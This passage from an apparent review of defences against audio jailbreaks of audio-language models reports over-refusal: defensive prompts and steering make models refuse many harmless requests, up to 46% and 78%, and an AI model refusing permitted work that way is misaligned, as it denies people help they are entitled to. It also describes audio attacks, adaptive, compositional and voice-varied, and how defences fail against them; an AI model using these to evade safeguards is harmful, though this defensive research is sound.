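Their first version damaged speech recognition, so they restricted the signal to some of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands. For each band $f$, they measured how strongly refusal depends on it, $g^s_f$, and how strongly transcription depends on it, $g^a_f$. They kept the 48 bands with the highest ratio

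$$s_f = \frac{g^s_f}{g^a_f + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. On Qwen2-Audio, the signal raised the word error rate from 6.85% to 8.70%, compared with 26.85% when it covered every band. The quality of the model's answers in conversation fell from 6.25 to 5.69 on a ten-point scale, which the paper calls negligible.

Across four models, the average success rate of AdvWave, an established gradient-based audio attack, fell from 53.5% to 4.6%. The rate for the attack by Gupta and colleagues, which the team had not used to build the signal, fell from 29.3% to 1.9%. The rate for persuasive requests read aloud fell only from 41.2% to 36.0%. This makes sense because the defence works on the sound, and a persuasive request does not rely on unusual acoustics.

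The paper offers a theoretical reason to expect the signal to work on new attacks. Let $\hat R$ be the average error on $n$ training examples, where a higher error means a weaker tendency to refuse, and let $R$ be the average error in real use. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This bound assumes that real attacks come from the same distribution as the training examples, which no longer holds when an attacker adapts to the defence. It also assumes that the signal was chosen before anyone saw those examples, but Jin and colleagues fitted their signal to them.

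The paper's own adaptive test shows how much the assumption matters. On LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% of the time with the protective signal. A version adapted to the defence did only 11.9% worse than the original attack did without one. That puts its success rate at about 66% if the figure means percentage points, or 69% if it means a proportion. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against five other defences, including random noise and two kinds of defensive prompt. The paper describes the protective signal's result as strong robustness, but although it was the best of the six defences, it stopped few of the attacks designed for it.

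### Correcting the model's activations

Defences inside the model change the vectors its layers produce while leaving the weights alone. Djanibekov and colleagues started from the idea that an attack works mainly through a small number of sensitive neurons, the individual units within a layer. They compared each neuron's activation on an adversarial recording with its activation on the clean version, averaging over the $L$ positions in the input:

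$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} \big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n) - A_i(x_n)\big|$$

Here $x_n$ is the clean input at position $n$, $\delta_n$ is the change made by the attack, and $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. They then tried to correct the neurons with the largest differences by setting them to zero, adding a constant, or replacing their values with those from the clean recording (activation patching).

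Without a defence, attacks on Qwen2-Audio succeeded 79.5% of the time on average, and every time for one voice on requests about bombs. Patching stopped up to 99% of these attacks, and worked best when applied to the language model rather than the encoder. Patching 5% of the language model's neurons left answer quality unchanged and raised the word error rate on clear speech only from 2.64% to 3.15%.

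The 99% figure overstates the protection the defence would give in use, because the patches came from the clean recording. A real system wouldn't have that recording, and if it did, it could give it to the model directly. The system would have to take the patches from a denoised copy of the incoming audio. The team used denoised copies to measure answer quality, so the safety and quality figures are for different versions of the defence.

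The denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so patching added little except better answers (6.80 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.28 for the denoiser). The safety check looked for phrases that signal compliance, so nonsense also counted as safe. Adding a constant to the encoder's neurons therefore gave a high defence rate even though the model got 86% of words wrong. Patching needs three times the usual computation. All the attacks were generated using the undefended model, so these results do not show how patching would do against an adaptive attack.

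Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, instead push the activations towards refusal. They give the model harmful spoken requests, first alone and then with a typed sentence of refusal added to the instructions. The difference between the average activations gives a vector $v$ for each layer. Adding $v$ directly would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so they find the ten main directions along which activations for harmless requests vary, put them in a matrix $U$, and remove them from $v$:

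$$v_\perp = (I - UU^{\top})\,v, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_\perp$$

where $h$ is a layer's activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. On Qwen2-Audio, the attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 10.8% on one set of spoken harmful requests and from 48.8% to 18.0% on AJailBench, a collection of audio jailbreaks. General conversation scores hardly changed.

Two more obvious steering vectors, both taken from speech alone, made attacks more successful. One pointed from harmful requests towards harmless ones, and adding it raised attack success on the first set from 51.6% to 84.0%. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to harmful and harmless speech occupying separate regions in every layer. The work on refusal directions suggests, more simply, that this vector weakens the signal that triggers refusal. That explanation does not cover the other vector, which pointed from answered requests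 towards refused ones and raised attack success to 90.8%.

Steering preserves the weights but changes the model's computation. If a developer leaves it on for typed input, freezing no longer guarantees that the model handles text as it did before. Adding a defensive system prompt to typed input also removes this guarantee, which applies only when the model receives identical text.

### A trained gate on a frozen model

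Liao and colleagues use a gate to limit when the correction applies. Their AEGIS system keeps the original model frozen and trains two additions. A small network reads a middle layer and gives each input a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If the score passes a threshold, low-rank adapters in the later layers come on:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, g\, B(A(h))$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two thin matrices. For inputs below the threshold, the model computes what it did before.

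Across six models and three collections of audio jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies fell from 17.9% to 0.4% when the training data included examples from the same collections. When the researchers left the tested collection out of training, the share averaged 2.6%, although Voxtral Small still gave unsafe replies to 10.3% and 13.2% of the attacks in two of the collections. Refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming rose by about six percentage points on average. On Qwen2-Audio, they rose by 5.3 points with the gate and 21.9 points with adapters that were always on.

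Liao and colleagues also tested several other defences on Qwen2-Audio. One, from *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* by Yang, Qu and colleagues, retrains the model and aims to avoid the excessive refusals that ordinary safety fine-tuning tends to cause. The table gives the share of unsafe replies. SACRED-Bench, from *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, supplied conversations between several speakers.

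| Defence on Qwen2-Audio | AJailBench | JALMBench selection | SACRED-Bench dialogues | Extra refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Protective signal (ALMGuard) | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 points |
| Refusal steering (SARSteer) | 4.4% | 6.1% | 26.9% | +41.6 points |
| Retraining (Yang and colleagues) | 11.6% | 26.3% | 38.7% | +11.3 points |
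| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 points |
| Transcribing first with Whisper | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 points |
| Gate and adapters (AEGIS) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

AEGIS clearly did best, but its developers ran the comparison and had to retrain the rival methods on their own data. ALMGuard may have failed partly because these collections contain many attacks that do not use optimised sound. SARSteer's result is harder to reconcile with its developers' report that it did not worsen responses to harmless requests, because here the model refused 78% of such requests, up from 37%. The two teams used different harmless requests and different training data, and either difference could have affected the result.

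Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test AEGIS against adaptive attacks. This is a large gap in the evidence, because noise and ALMGuard also reduced the success of old recordings to a few percent.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training builds the adaptive attacker into the training process. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, applied it to speech models built on two sizes of Flan-T5. At each step, they computed a change $\delta$ that pushed the current model towards complying with a spoken harmful request $x$, then adjusted the trainable weights $\theta$ to make it refuse the altered recording:

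$$\min_\theta \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y_{\text{refuse}}\big), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{comply}}\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the given reply. Rounds of this alternated with ordinary training on harmless questions. The harmful recordings came to only four hours, compared with up to 150 hours of harmless ones. The team trained low-rank adapters, so the method does not depend on rewriting the backbone's original weights.

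They then attacked each finished model directly, with full access to its weights. Under the strongest attack, the larger model gave safe replies to 71.2% of harmful questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 12.1% with no safety training. For the smaller model, the best result was 33.3%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary safety training.

Several details make the gain less certain. The test set had 66 questions, so 71.2% is 47 safe replies and 48.5% is 32. The automated judge found only 65% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe. If it missed unsafe replies at the same rate here and raised no false alarms, the true figure for the larger model would be about 56%. The gain also depended heavily on the amount of harmless training data. With 25 hours instead of 150, the larger model's safe replies under attack fell to 18.2%, well below the result of ordinary safety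 training.

It is also unclear whether adversarial training makes the models worse in ordinary use. Alexos and colleagues found that replies to harmful questions became slightly more relevant after training, but did not report how well the models then answered harmless questions.

For text models, researchers have tried related methods that do not need a new adversarial prompt at every training step. Continuous adversarial training alters the input embeddings, latent adversarial training alters the activations inside the model, and circuit breaking trains the model to disrupt the internal vectors that lead to harmful text. The protection from circuit breaking can depend on the kind of attack. Schwinn and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model protected this way and found that it resisted text attacks but not attacks on its input embeddings.

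### Would a hardened backbone stay protected behind an encoder?

A developer might harden a text model, then freeze it and attach an audio encoder. Audio training weakened refusals in the models that Roh and colleagues fine-tuned, but freezing would prevent this by preserving the hardened weights. Whether the protection would work on audio depends on which input vectors the hardening covered.

Suppose that, after hardening, the refusal margin $g$ is at least $m > 0$ for every input in some region $S$. If everything in the reachable set $R$ lies inside $S$, then

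$$\min_{e \in R} g(e) \ge \min_{e \in S} g(e) \ge m$$

and the protection carries over to every playable sound. If $R$ extends beyond $S$, nothing follows for the sounds outside. In the toy model with words at −1 and 1, hardening within 0.1 of each word would leave the gap at 0 untouched.

Measurements by Kielian and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem, because their connector placed ordinary speech far from any word embedding. Training on small changes to word embeddings would probably miss that region. Training on larger changes might cover it, but could make the model refuse more harmless requests. However, the attacks that defeated circuit breaking could move the input vectors anywhere, and an attacker using sound cannot. A backbone that fails against those attacks might still resist every vector that sound can produce through a particular connector.

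The audio experiments above do not settle the question. Alexos and colleagues hardened their models with the encoder already attached, so the models trained on vectors that sound can produce, but only through that encoder and connector. The S-Mistral-FT model from *SpeechGuard* has a frozen backbone with ordinary refusal training, which had no measurable benefit under attack. Nobody had hardened that backbone against altered vectors. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* describes another approach, SEA, which trains a model on synthetic vectors that stand in for harmful sounds or images. SEA needs no harmful recordings, but its protection would also depend on whether the synthetic vectors resemble those that real attacks produce.

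### Checks around the model

Transcribing the audio first gives the backbone ordinary text embeddings. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, it reduced unsafe replies to the multi-speaker dialogues from 42.5% to 3.2%, with almost no extra refusals. But on the JALMBench selection, unsafe replies rose from 16.7% to 31.1%. Those attacks include disguised and multilingual requests, which a clean transcript may have made easier for the model to understand. A transcript also loses everything except the words, and many products accept audio because they need the rest of the sound.

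Discrete audio tokens keep more of the sound and prevent an attacker from using values that fall between tokens, but the attacker can still search for a harmful sequence of tokens. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* lists a white-box attack of this kind, and Su and colleagues name SpeechGPT as its target. Discrete tokens also don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In the *SpeechGuard* tests, before any attack, SpeechGPT gave safe and relevant replies to only 43.9% of harmful spoken questions, compared with 53.3% of the same questions in text. Using discrete tokens also rules out a strictly frozen backbone.

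Separate filters can check the input, the reply or both. A filter on the reply can catch dangerous instructions whatever sound caused them, but it is less useful against a false command, such as an order to make a payment, because the command looks harmless as text. In live conversation, the filter must also either run while the model is speaking or delay the reply.

Commercial safeguards do not always catch attacks that combine several sounds. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* used overlapping speech, conversations, and mixtures of speech with other sounds, accompanied by typed questions that contained nothing openly harmful. The attacks succeeded 66% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its guardrails fully on, far above the 1.81% that Yang and colleagues found for an earlier Gemini model on plain spoken questions. The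 researchers built a filter, SALMONN-Guard, that examines the speech, the other sounds and the text together, because checking each separately can miss harmful meaning that appears only when they are combined.

### The cost in refused requests

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (May 2026) tested two defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The defences were VoiceShield, a Whisper-based filter that checks the recording before the model receives it, and an instruction in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests. None of the attacks used gradients. The table gives average attack success rates, with refusals of harmless requests in the last row.

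| Spoken request | No defence | Input filter | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Set in a story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Mixed with harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voice and delivery, 20 tries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Varied sound processing, 20 tries | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
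| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

An attacker without access to the weights can therefore do well just by changing the wording or the voice. The 45.8% figure counts a request as broken if any of 20 versions worked, while the plain request got only one try, so some of the rise may come from the extra tries alone. Preparing and testing the 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for the story framing, which succeeded nearly as often.

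The filter was good at catching openly harmful wording but almost useless against changes of voice. The prompt helped against everything, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Averaged over the six rows of harmful requests, the filter prevented about 8 harmful answers per 100 requests and the prompt about 18. The filter added about 14 refusals per 100 harmless requests and the prompt about 29. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, both defences add between one and a half and two refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer they prevent. Most people's requests to a voice assistant are harmless, so this ratio could be much higher in ordinary use, although everyday questions are probably less likely to trigger a refusal than those in a safety benchmark.

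Some tests don't show when a defence makes a model refuse more legitimate requests. Lin and colleagues found that adding a defensive prompt to Qwen2-Audio lowered its score on general audio questions only slightly, from 7.43 to 7.31 out of ten. They then rewrote harmful requests as similar but legitimate ones, for example changing a question about faking a bank statement to one about obtaining an official copy. The model refused 63.6% of the legitimate versions with the prompt, up from 21.6% without it.
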